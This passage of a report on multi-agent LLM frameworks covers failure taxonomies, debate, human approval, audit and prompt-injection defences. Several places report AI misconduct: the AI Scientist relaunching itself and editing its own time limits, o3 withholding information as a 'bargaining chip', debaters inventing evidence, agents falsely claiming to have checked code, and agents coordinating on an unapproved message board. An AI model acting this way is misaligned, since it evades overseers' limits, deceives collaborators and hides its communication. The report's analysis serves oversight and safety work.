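| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths problems | 84.25 | 89.00 | 88.83 |
| ChatDev, short functions | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| ChatDev, whole programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |

All the repairs except AG2's new prompt changed who could end a conversation or when. The biggest gain was on whole programs, but the percentages there correspond to 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32. The rise of five could be due to chance, and 19 programs still failed.

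Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't be enough to prevent these failures. They draw on research into high-reliability organisations, such as those that run nuclear plants, which found that a badly organised group can fail even if its members are highly skilled. Their repairs support the claim that design affects how well a system works when the model stays the same. Testing whether stronger models would still fail in the same ways would require changing the model while keeping the design fixed.

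*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in cloud software, using the same design with three newer models. Repeated steps were the most common failure with all three, but there were 86 instances with GPT-OSS-120B and 36 with Gemini 3 Flash, which also diagnosed faults more accurately. The next table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent checked its answer incorrectly.

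| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 14 |
| Kimi-K2 | 83 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94 | 50 |

Jha and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that faulty checks strongly predict failure. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since an agent that had noticed its mistake might have corrected it and succeeded. Repetition was a much weaker predictor. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in more than half of both the failed and the successful runs, so MAST's most common failure mode may often be harmless.

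These results partly support Cemri and colleagues. The better model failed less often under the same design, which suggests that progress in models removes many failures. But even Gemini 3 Flash found the right cause in most of its attempts for only 74% of the faults, and at least once for 89%. Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned its stated plan in over half of its runs.

The comparison is limited because Jha and colleagues' agents each worked alone, so their failures can't have come from conversation. The paper's overall shares for the 14 failure modes also match those in the MAST paper to the decimal, which is very unlikely for a separate set of traces. The paper relies on those shares to claim that a separate control program would eliminate over two-thirds of the observed failures.

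### Giving up a correct answer

MAST has no separate label for an agent that abandons a correct answer because the others disagree. This failure is easiest to study in debates, where researchers can compare each agent's answer before and after it reads the others'.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three agents answer 100 questions from each of three tests, and repeated this five times. They compared a majority vote on the initial answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The models were GPT-4o-mini and two weaker ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after debate for some of the groups.

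| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons across the ten groups and three tests. It fell in every group on common-sense questions but rose in six of ten on maths. Many of the changes, including those for the three copies of GPT-4o-mini, are about the size of the reported uncertainty. The larger drops all occurred in groups with at least one of the weaker models.

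Wynn and colleagues found that agents often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading the others' reasoning. The researchers may have encouraged this by prompting each agent to use the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. The prompt came from earlier experiments by Du and colleagues, in which debate had outperformed voting.

A debate can do harm even when wrong groups are much more likely to change their minds than right ones. Suppose the initial vote is correct on a share *A* of the questions. Debate turns a share *r* of the wrong results into right ones and a share *c* of the right results into wrong ones. Accuracy after the debate is

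*A*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *A*)*r*,

so debate helps only if (1 − *A*)*r* is greater than *Ac*. If a group starts with 80 right answers out of 100, and debate rescues a quarter of the 20 wrong ones, the group gains five. If debate also spoils 7.5% of the 80 right ones, the group loses six. The more accurate the group is at the start, the more it has to lose.

Other research describes how wrong answers can prevail over correct ones. According to Wynn and colleagues, Estornell and Liu found in 2024 that agents in the minority tend to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it is correct. Agarwal and Khanna had one agent state a true answer calmly and another argue for a false one with confidence and emotion. The language model judging the exchange often chose the false answer.

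Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe similar cases from their forecasting experiment. On one question, agents that criticised each other's forecasts talked a correct minority out of its view. On another, later agents in a chain turned thin evidence from earlier ones into a confident probability without checking it. A third group, which had to reach a consensus, settled near the midpoint of its estimates. These are single cases, but they suggest that how agents work together influences which mistake they make.

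### When debate helps

A fair test of debate has to account for the extra model calls it requires. Researchers usually compare debate with self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the program takes the most common answer. Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Be Going MAD?*, found that debate did not reliably beat this simpler method. They also found that debate was sensitive to its settings, and that some versions improved a good deal with tuning, especially when they adjusted how strongly agents were instructed to agree.

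Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that the failures stem from the goals the agents are given. They tested pairs of different models on finding errors in GPT-4's answers, where the models tended to make different mistakes. A judge that always chose the right answer when either model had it would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

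In competitive debate, two agents argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. For four of the six pairs of models tested, debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that gives most weight to catching errors. The debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence. When the agents sought consensus instead, they often repeated each other, and the result was close to the average of the two models. Consensus beat both models only when they were about equally good. Otherwise the stronger agent tended to give up correct judgements to reach agreement.

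Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation. A judge starts with some evidence about whether an answer contains an error, which they express as log-odds Λ₀. Each debater's message then adds to it:

Λ = Λ₀ + *l*_A + *l*_B, where *l* = log [P(message | error) / P(message | no error)].

If a debater's goal is to win, it may send an equally damning message whether or not there is an error. The message is then equally probable in both cases, so *l* is zero and a perfectly rational judge learns nothing from the debate. A less rational judge may do worse than it would have without the debate, because a persuasive but uninformative message can still change its verdict. In a consensus-seeking debate, the messages may contain useful information, but the agents drop the disagreements that could have changed the verdict.

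For their alternative, collaborative debate, they instructed the agents to add missing evidence and accept each other's correct points. It was the only version that beat the better single model on average, and Chen and colleagues report that it also beat self-consistency with the same number of tokens. The agents also had to state how confident they were and support claims with quotations, which a program checked word for word. Some of the gain may have come from these requirements rather than the change of goal.

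The theory is weaker evidence than the experiments. Chen and colleagues prove that collaborative debate is at least as good as consensus, and consensus at least as good as competition. But they assume the worst stable outcome for competition and the best for the other two, so the ranking partly follows from those assumptions. They acknowledge that other researchers have found settings where competitive debate informs the judge. The proofs also assume that collaborative agents aim to provide information, which a prompt can't guarantee.

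Together, the experiments suggest that debate is most likely to help when the agents are about equally capable but make different mistakes, and when their instructions favour new evidence over winning or agreeing. Debate also seems to work better on maths problems than on common-sense questions, perhaps because agents can check each other's calculations step by step.

### Fading roles and endless thanks

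Agents can also be too agreeable when they have nothing left to discuss, as when CAMEL's agents endlessly exchange thanks and goodbyes. A polite model will readily answer "thank you", and when replies are automatic, neither agent can end the exchange by staying silent unless the developer has allowed empty replies.

Apart from the model's training, agents in CAMEL may swap roles because the role description makes up a smaller share of what the model reads as the conversation grows. If an agent has a 200-token role description and each message is 500 tokens, the description is 29% of the text after one message but only about 2% after 19. The rest includes many messages from the other agents, which the model may start to imitate. Repeating the role description near the end of the prompt might help, but it would use more tokens.

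Agents seldom fail to keep their roles this visibly in the MAST traces, where stepping outside a role accounts for only 1.5% of failures. Developers had probably learned from systems like CAMEL by then, and many later systems gave each agent a narrower job.

### Agents that don't share

Withholding information accounts for 0.8% of the failures in MAST, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found much more of it in an experiment designed to make sharing as easy as possible. Ten copies of the same model played 20 rounds of a game with 100 pieces of information, divided among them at the start. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory showed who had which piece. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked without penalty, and the sender kept a copy.

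Agents earned revenue only for their own tasks, but the instructions told them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. The best strategy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task once it is complete. A task takes two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy finished 204 on average.

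Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, the agents mainly had to send what others needed, which tested cooperation. When the program sent every requested piece, the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks, which tested competence. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204. The last column gives the percentage of requests that led to a truthful reply in the ordinary game, which can exceed 100% because some agents sent pieces without a request.

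| | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 108.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 87.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 65.9 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 60.1 |
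| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 77.0 |

The results for o3 are the clearest sign of poor cooperation. It did nearly perfectly when the program sent the pieces of information, but very badly when the agents had to. It also wrote about withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of its private notes, compared with 0.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading and agents lost nothing by sharing. Such notes may not show the real cause of a model's choices, but these match o3's behaviour.

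Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same category, which is harder to justify. It answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game, and its score fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests instead. Unwillingness to share would have lowered its score in both cases. The program sent requests to every agent that held a missing piece, so the agents may have struggled with the number of messages.

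The title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less is also uncertain. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general capability and performance in the game (*r* = 0.16), but they tested only eight models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. A stronger model can do much worse than a weaker one from the same company, as o3 did compared with o3-mini. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

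Small changes to the game helped. A bonus of a tenth of a task's revenue for each piece sent almost tripled o3's output, though this was still about half of what the program achieved. Spelling out the best strategy in the instructions raised o3's output by 83% and GPT-5-mini's by 99%. Yadav and colleagues suggest explicit instructions for models that lack competence and bonuses for models that don't cooperate. But GPT-5-mini, which they had classed as uncooperative, gained more from the instructions than from the bonus (75%). A developer would probably do best to start with the instructions, which take little effort to add and improved every model.

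Hiding the other agents' revenues, along with system messages and the agent's own earlier notes, more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Who sees which message can therefore affect whether agents help each other, and the best choice may differ between models.

### Failures that need a second agent

Unlike conformity and bargaining, most of MAST's failure modes can occur without other agents. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found many of the same problems in agents working alone. When a user's request left out a detail that a tool needed, models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking. Web agents that completed 40% to 50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. They failed mostly by losing track of the goal or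 getting stuck in loops.

Only two failure modes in MAST strictly require a second agent: withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up 2.7% of the failures. The largest mode in the "inter-agent misalignment" group is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, which happens within a single agent.

Ishfaq and Melo looked for clear misunderstandings between agents to build ToMAS, a test of whether models can keep track of what other agents know. They searched MAST traces labelled as inter-agent misalignment. Their first inventory had 423 such traces, but they set aside 258 from AG2 because these paired an assistant with a program that only ran code and had no beliefs or intentions to misread. In a later pass over 242 traces from other systems, they excluded 146 that didn't fit their criteria, 36 that had no suitable second agent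 and 21 that were ambiguous. The remaining 39 cases probably undercount such misunderstandings, since each trace also had to show what the agent should have done instead.

Each of these cases became a question about what the other agent knew and what the first agent should have done. Ishfaq and Melo used these questions to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but with their settings, training changed its weights by at most about seven millionths. The model passed the same 2 of 28 test questions before and after, so the experiment can't show whether this kind of training would help.

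Conversation may cause more failures than the 2.7% figure suggests, because a MAST label describes what went wrong and may not show where the problem started. In the earlier database example, an annotator might blame the script writer for disobeying the task specification, even though other agents had dropped the condition about Maria in their retelling. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to systems that learn who should talk to whom, notes that some problems span several stages and spread through later interactions. To estimate how much harm the conversation does, researchers have to give the same task and tools to a single agent and compare the results.

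MAST also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with a taxonomy based on research papers and on problems that developers reported on GitHub, and finds that 63% of the GitHub problems belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. The exact share is uncertain, because for 50 of the problems the original method gave 66% and a closer look gave 78%. However, MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination than the other taxonomy does.

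MAST's categories also reflect the systems it came from, in which agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private, as agents working for different people might. It adds failures that MAST lacks, such as a team never discovering that a member has a capability the team needs. It also argues that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps don't arise when each agent has its own context. This seems wrong for repeated steps, at least in the ordinary sense of the term, because Jha and colleagues' agents worked entirely alone and repeating steps was their most common failure on the list.

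## How can people steer, stop and audit the conversation?

In AutoGen's original design, a person takes part in a conversation through the same interface as an agent. How much control this gives them depends mostly on when the program asks for their input. Each agent has a setting for this, and AG2 describes its three values:

| Mode | When the program asks the person | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
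| NEVER | Never | Stop the program from outside |
| TERMINATE | When the conversation is about to end | Let it end, or reply and continue it |
| ALWAYS | At every message the agent receives | Reply, skip the turn or end the conversation |

TERMINATE is the default for a basic conversable agent. It lets the person review results but not actions beforehand, because the agents have already run their code by the time the program prompts for input. The person's reply also resets the count of automatic replies, so a limit of ten allows up to ten more after each intervention.

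In ALWAYS mode, the person can stop code before it runs. But the user proxy runs the code if they press Enter to skip their turn, so someone who keeps doing this without reading the code has in effect approved all of it.

Wu and colleagues recommend the ALWAYS mode for early development because it helps developers evaluate the assistant, improve its prompt and find unusual cases. They suggest considering NEVER after success on a small scale, but such success is weak evidence that rare failures won't occur. After 30 independent supervised runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

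### Instructions and rules

A developer could write "Ask before you delete anything" in an agent's system message. The model will probably comply most of the time, but nothing in the program guarantees it. The developer could instead withhold the delete function, run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that holds only copies of the files, or make the function ask a person for approval. The model could still request a deletion, but it couldn't delete the original files without a person's approval.

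Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend limiting what agents can do, because nobody can make an agent's reasoning completely reliable. They compare this to how companies manage their staff. A company doesn't try to control how an analyst thinks, but it lets only certain people authorise large payments.

The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that ran experiments and wrote papers about them, is an example of what can happen when agents run without strict limits. In one run, its code kept relaunching itself until someone intervened. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. So putting a limit in code isn't enough if the agent can change that code.

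A rule that an agent cannot change can still be badly written. Agent Framework's middleware is code that runs around an agent's actions and can block a tool call. An example from Microsoft blocks any call whose inputs contain the word "password". The model's output cannot switch this check off, but the check would miss a real password in a field called "login" and would block a harmless search for advice on choosing a password.

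Restrictions also make agents less useful. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes this trade-off for Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that helps operate cloud services. Human review makes the agent safer but limits how much it can do alone. It can work alone with permanent credentials, but this increases the risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control from the model to the runtime around it. In October 2026, Microsoft recommended giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its current task and recording the reason for every decision to allow or deny a request.

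### Pausing for approval

AutoGen's documentation shows that Microsoft's guide to migrating from AutoGen to Agent Framework is only partly right when it states that an AutoGen team runs continuously once started, with no built-in way to pause for human input or save its progress.

One option is to add a user proxy to the team. According to Microsoft's *human in the loop*, the run then pauses at the user proxy's turn until the person answers. The program can't save or resume the team's state during the pause, so Microsoft recommends this method only for quick decisions, such as clicking an approval button.

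When a person may take a while to answer, the developer can let the run end and start another with their answer. The team can stop after a set number of turns or when an agent hands off to the user. In one example, an agent without a weather tool hands off when asked about the weather in New York. The user replies that it is sunny, and the agent continues the conversation.

Between runs, the program can save the team's state to a file, including the messages and whose turn is next. In an example from Microsoft's *Managing State*, a team writes a short poem about Lake Tanganyika. After a reset, the team can't recall the poem, but it quotes the last line correctly once the program loads the saved state. Saving and loading take only a few lines of code, although custom agents save an empty state unless the developer adds code to save their data.

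AutoGen also has `pause` and `resume` functions. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat* describes them as experimental, and they do nothing unless the agents contain code to handle them. It also warns that saving the state of a running team may produce inconsistent results. AutoGen teams can therefore pause for a person, contrary to the guide, but the guide is right that they can't reliably save their progress during a run.

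In Agent Framework, any workflow step can send a person a request, for example to approve a draft. The program later returns the person's answer with the request's ID, so it can match answers to requests when several are open.

| Method | While the person decides | Can the program shut down and resume later? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, user proxy in the team | The run waits | No |
| AutoGen, separate runs | The run has ended | Yes, if it saves the state |
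| AutoGen, `pause` | Depends on the developer's code | Not reliably |
| Agent Framework, request | The workflow waits | Yes, with checkpoints |

The two frameworks' examples also differ in what counts as approval. In the Agent Framework example, the workflow releases the text only if the person's whole reply is "approved", so "Approved, but fix the date" leads to a revision. In the AutoGen example, an assistant writes a poem and the run ends when a message contains "APPROVE". The program doesn't check who wrote the word, so the assistant could end the run itself by writing "Reply APPROVE if you like it".

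Approval is also of little use after an agent has acted. A user proxy gets its turn after another agent has responded, and in the 2025 version of AutoGen that agent may already have used its tools. The person therefore needs a turn before the agent that carries out the action, or the tool itself has to request confirmation. AG2's *human in the loop* describes the second approach, in which a tool pauses to confirm that the user wants to run a command.

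In a fixed rotation, a person placed between a coder and a code executor can object, but the executor still gets the next turn. The developer therefore also has to end the run or skip the executor after a refusal. If a model selects the speakers, it may skip the person, so a required approval again depends on the model following an instruction, unless the developer overrides the selection with a function.

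Agent Framework's version of Magentic-One can ask a person to review the plan, approve tool calls or help when the team stalls. Reviewing the plan probably gives less control than approving tool calls, since agents in the original Magentic-One didn't have to follow the plan exactly.

Asking people for more approvals doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Reid and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system that usually works and stop checking it carefully. Over time, they may also lose the skills to check it. In one of their examples, a project manager approves an agent's technical design because it fits the schedule and the budget, but lacks the engineering knowledge to judge its security. Approvals are probably best reserved for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and the person is probably best shown the exact action instead of an agent's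 summary of it.

Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* describes a cancellation token that stops a run immediately but may leave the team in an inconsistent state. The external stop signal is less abrupt, but it lets the current agent finish first. Neither undoes what the agents have already done, and a long job that an agent started on another system may continue after the conversation ends. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, from October 2026, notes that users expect "cancellation that stops the work itself".

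### Finding the step that went wrong

After a failure, a log of tool calls can show which agent deleted a file. It is much harder to find the earlier message that led to the deletion, such as the retelling in the database example that left out Maria.

Researchers call this problem failure attribution. The main benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with its decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have reversed the failure. If no single correction would have done so, the decisive error is the step whose correction would have helped most. The 126 runs from automatically generated teams average 8.7 steps, while the 58 from hand-built systems such as Magentic-One average 51.6.

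In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their method with five earlier ones. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step, as a percentage averaged over six language models.

| Method | Automatically generated teams | Hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| Read it step by step | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Repeatedly halve the trace | 25.1 | 8.3 |
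| A2P | 21.0 | 8.3 |
| ECHO | 32.3 | 16.7 |
| DCFA | 44.8 | 20.7 |

If every run had the average length, a random guess at the decisive step would be right about 11% of the time for the shorter runs and 2% for the longer ones. DCFA does much better, but it still misses the step in more than half of the shorter runs and about four-fifths of the longer ones. It found the step in two or three more of the 58 longer runs than ECHO did. GPT-5, the best model on those runs, found the right step in 14 of them, though newer models may do better.

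DCFA first has a model list the small errors in a trace and draw a graph of which steps depended on which. The model adds a link between two steps only if it judges that the later one needed the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about. From this graph, it picks a likely culprit. DCFA then examines the steps linked to the culprit by estimating how much each correction would help:

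Δ*S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ₋₁,

where *S*ᵢ measures how similar the final answer would be to the correct one if the first *i* steps were right.

In DCFA, a model writes the corrected steps, leaves the later ones unchanged, and simulates the outcome without rerunning the agents. In a real conversation, agents that received a corrected message would probably have replied differently. DCFA also uses the correct answer, whereas a developer investigating a real failure may know only that the answer was wrong. Its accuracy in practice could therefore be lower.

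Even people might disagree about what caused one of the failed runs, in which three agents had to find a missing character in a program in Unlambda, an obscure language. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking. At step 12, the assistant made up a solution based on them, and the team gave the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues identify step 12 as the decisive error because correcting it would have helped most. A developer might still prefer to fix the web agent, since incomplete definitions could cause other failures later.

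This analysis takes about 300 seconds per run, compared with 31 for ECHO. That is acceptable after a serious failure but would be slow for checking thousands of runs.

Even when an auditor finds the right step, the message there may not show why the agent acted as it did. A model can write "I have checked the code" without having checked anything, and agents in the MAST traces sometimes acted against their own stated reasoning. An auditor can check messages against independent records, for example to see whether the agent ever opened the file it claimed to have read. To find out whether a particular message influenced a decision, a developer can change the message and repeat the step several times. This takes more work than reading the transcript, but it doesn't rely on the agent's own explanation.

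### Text from outside

The name on a message can mislead other agents as well as auditors. When a web agent summarises a page and sends the summary to a group chat, AutoGen labels the message with the web agent's name, even though the content came from outside the team. If the page contains false claims or instructions, the other agents may treat them as part of the team's work.

A shared transcript also weakens the separation between agents' permissions. Suppose one agent can read web pages, a second can read staff records, and a third can send email. Each has limited access, but in a group chat the third agent receives everything the other two report. It could include someone's salary in an email to a supplier, or act on a claim from an unreliable website. Reid and colleagues point out that if nothing limits how agents share information, such leaks can happen without malice or a mistake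 in the access settings, even when every agent does its job correctly.

The most direct defence is to send messages only to the agents that need them. In this example, the email agent could receive the finished text and an address instead of the whole conversation. An agent that reads outside pages could return only fixed fields, such as a price and a date, which leave little room for unwanted instructions. These restrictions make the conversation less flexible, and a field can still contain a false price.

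Developers can also mark outside text so that models can distinguish it from the team's own messages, but a model may ignore the mark, as it may ignore any other instruction. Rules in the surrounding program are more dependable. They can limit which outside addresses an agent may contact, check tool calls and their results, or require a person's approval before anything leaves the organisation.

Microsoft's hosting service for agents gives each agent its own identity and runs each session in a separate sandbox. But several of its other defences, including controls on outgoing connections and checks on tool calls, were still in preview in October 2026, and Microsoft didn't recommend using preview features in production.

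### Unintelligible chatter

In 2023, Wu and colleagues warned that larger systems might become hard to log and adjust, and that developers without tools to track and debug them risked "incomprehensible, unintelligible chatter among agents". They cited a 2017 paper in which negotiating agents' messages drifted away from normal English when researchers trained both sides together.

Agents in today's frameworks mostly still write readable English, and the tools for recording what they do have improved. Microsoft's hosting service, for example, records traces by default for agents built with its libraries. But long runs are still hard to understand even when the messages are readable, as the results on failure attribution show. Agents may also communicate outside the conversation that the developer designed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in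 an evaluation had coordinated through a message board that nobody had approved. An auditor who reads only the official group chat would miss such messages, so the logs also need to cover tool calls, shared files and network connections.

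## How do graph-based frameworks coordinate agents instead?

The spreadsheet task needed only two nodes in LangGraph, "write" and "run", with the steps and routes fixed in advance. Suppose the user also wants the program to email the average price to a customer, but only after a person approves.

### One run in LangGraph

This graph has four nodes. "Write" prompts a language model for code, "run" executes it, "confirm" requests a person's approval, and "send" emails the customer. Fixed edges lead from the start to "write" and from "write" to "run". A conditional edge is a function that reads the state and returns the name of the next node. The conditional edge after "run" leads back to "write" if there is an error and otherwise to "confirm". After "confirm", execution continues to "send" or ends, depending on the person's answer.

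The nodes read and update a shared state instead of sending each other messages. In this example, the state holds the task, the latest code, the latest error, the average and a list of attempts. Each node returns only the values it changes. By default, a new value replaces the old one, but the developer can attach a rule, called a reducer, that combines the two. A reducer that appends would keep every version of the code in the list of attempts.

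The default can trap a program in a loop. If "run" succeeds but returns only the average, the old error stays in the state, and the conditional edge leads back to "write". "run" therefore also has to clear the error.

As LangChain explains, LangGraph runs a graph in rounds called super-steps. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, while nodes that run in sequence each have their own. After each one, LangGraph can save a checkpoint. Each row of this invented run is one checkpoint:

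| Super-step | Node | Change to the state | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | None (the state is empty) | Start |
| – | – | The user's task | Write |
| 1 | Write | Code that averages "price" | Run |
| 2 | Run | An error that lists the real column names | Write |
| 3 | Write | Code that averages "unit_price" | Run |
| 4 | Run | The average, with the error cleared | Confirm |
| 5 | Confirm | The person's approval | Send |
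| 6 | Send | A note that the email has gone out | None |

"Write" and "run" form a cycle that repeats until the code works. In recent versions, LangGraph stops a run after 10,007 super-steps by default. Each attempt takes two super-steps, so a model that never got the code right could fail about 5,000 times before reaching the limit. The developer should probably set a much lower limit.

In the fifth super-step, "confirm" calls the `interrupt` function with the question and the text of the email. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, LangGraph then saves the state and waits indefinitely. If it saves to a database, the program can shut down and resume days later. When the person answers, the node starts again from its first line, and the `interrupt` call returns the answer. If "confirm" notifies a colleague before it pauses, the colleague therefore gets a second notification.

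Crashes cause a similar problem. If the program crashed after sending the email but before LangGraph saved the result, "send" would run again and the customer would get two emails. To prevent this, the node could give each email an ID and check whether one with that ID has already gone out. LangChain's *Checkpointers* adds that in LangGraph's JavaScript version, even the safest setting lets a step begin before the previous save finishes, so a crash can lose recent checkpoints. The fastest setting saves nothing until the run ends or pauses.

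Developers can also use checkpoints to investigate a failure. They can return to the state after the second super-step, edit the error message and continue from there. LangGraph stores the edit as a new checkpoint and keeps the original. Developers can then test whether a particular value led to a bad outcome, which is hard to tell from a transcript. But all the later steps run again, including the model calls, so replays may differ even without an edit. A replay from just before "send" would also send another email.

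### Turns and information

AutoGen added graph-based coordination, called GraphFlow, in May 2025. AutoGen's *release notes* (2025) compare it to a selector group chat in which a directed graph determines the next speaker. Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)* distinguishes the execution graph, which determines who acts next, from the message graph, which determines who receives each message. By default every agent receives every message, and the developer has to add filters to change that.

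In one of Microsoft's examples, a writer drafts a paragraph about climate change, two editors "independently" revise it for grammar and style, and a final reviewer merges their versions. No edge connects the editors. The first editor's prompt was 144 tokens long and its output was 113, while the second editor's prompt was 263. The extra 119 tokens are about the length of the first editor's version, so the second editor's prompt apparently included it. This did no harm, because the first editor had changed nothing. But if the two had been judging whether the paragraph was accurate, the first editor's judgment might have influenced the second's.

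Filters can remove too much. In another of Microsoft's examples, one agent lists 20 ideas for reducing plastic waste, a second reviews them and a third writes a summary. The list was 555 tokens long and the review 625, but the third agent read only 663 tokens, so it can't have read both in full. Its summary mostly describes the reviewer's suggestions, such as clearer labels on refill stations, and hardly mentions the original ideas.

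GraphFlow inspired the Workflow in Microsoft's Agent Framework, where edges also carry the messages. A node, or "executor", can be an agent, an ordinary function or another workflow. It sends messages of a declared type along its outgoing edges, and the executors at the other end start when a message arrives. It can also send a message to only one of them. In an example from Microsoft, the first executor sends requests that begin with "image:" to an executor that writes captions, and all others to a writer.

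The table compares how four designs control turns and information.

| | Who acts next | Who reads what |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | A rule or a model picks a speaker each turn | Everyone reads everything |
| GraphFlow | Edges determine it | Everyone reads everything, unless the developer adds filters |
| LangGraph | Edges determine it, or a node names its successor | Nodes read the shared state, or a part of it |
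| Workflow | Edges determine it, as messages arrive | Only the recipient reads a message, though executors can also share state |

GraphFlow controls turns like the other graphs but shares information like a group chat, so a graph doesn't necessarily keep information private. LangGraph also allows the opposite combination, in which a model chooses the next node at every step but each node receives only the values it needs.

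Workflow links the two decisions more closely, because receiving a message makes an executor run. If an executor needs information but shouldn't act yet, the developer can put the information in the shared state.

### The word "approve"

Microsoft's guide to migrating from AutoGen builds the same small team in both frameworks. A writer drafts a paragraph about solar power, a reviewer checks it and an editor finishes it.

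In the GraphFlow version, the writer, reviewer and editor are all agents that call a model. The editor runs only if the review contains "approve", so "I cannot approve this" also lets the draft through. If the review doesn't contain the word, the run ends, because the graph has no edge from the reviewer back to the writer.

In the Workflow version, the executors exchange messages declared as strings (text). The reviewer sends either "approve:" or "revise:" followed by the draft, and the editor accepts the draft only if the message starts with "approve:". The next table shows how the two checks would treat some reviews a model might write.

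| Review | Did the reviewer approve? | Contains "approve" | Starts with "approve:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I approve this draft." | Yes | Accepted | Rejected |
| "Approved." | Yes | Rejected (capital A) | Rejected |
| "I cannot approve this." | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| "approve: once the figures are right" | Not yet | Accepted | Accepted |

Declaring the message a string doesn't change these results, because all four reviews are strings. The prefix works in Microsoft's example only because ordinary code writes it. That version uses no model: the "writer" copies the user's request, and the "reviewer" approves any text that contains "solar", and the request already contains that word.

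A separate field for the reviewer's decision solves the problem. The reviewer returns `approved`, which must be true or false, and `comments`, which can contain any text. The edge to the editor tests only `approved`, so the wording of the comments can't trigger it.

Microsoft's *Edges* uses this method in a spam filter. A model fills in a field named `is_spam`, and one edge leads to the spam handler if the field is true, while another leads to an email assistant if it is false. If the program can't read the model's answer, it follows neither edge. This avoids sending the email to the wrong place, but the workflow ends without output. A developer should probably add a third route for unreadable answers so that emails don't disappear unnoticed.

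The `approved` field makes the decision easy to read, but the decision can still be wrong. A model could set it to true and then list serious errors in the comments. Two values may also be too few. In the plastic-waste example, the reviewer wrote "APPROVE" after suggesting improvements to all 20 ideas, when "approve with changes" would have been more accurate.

Such a field doesn't require a graph, and developers who use a graph can still make the mistake. One of Microsoft's examples for Agent Framework is a group chat that ends when the reviewer's last message contains "approve".

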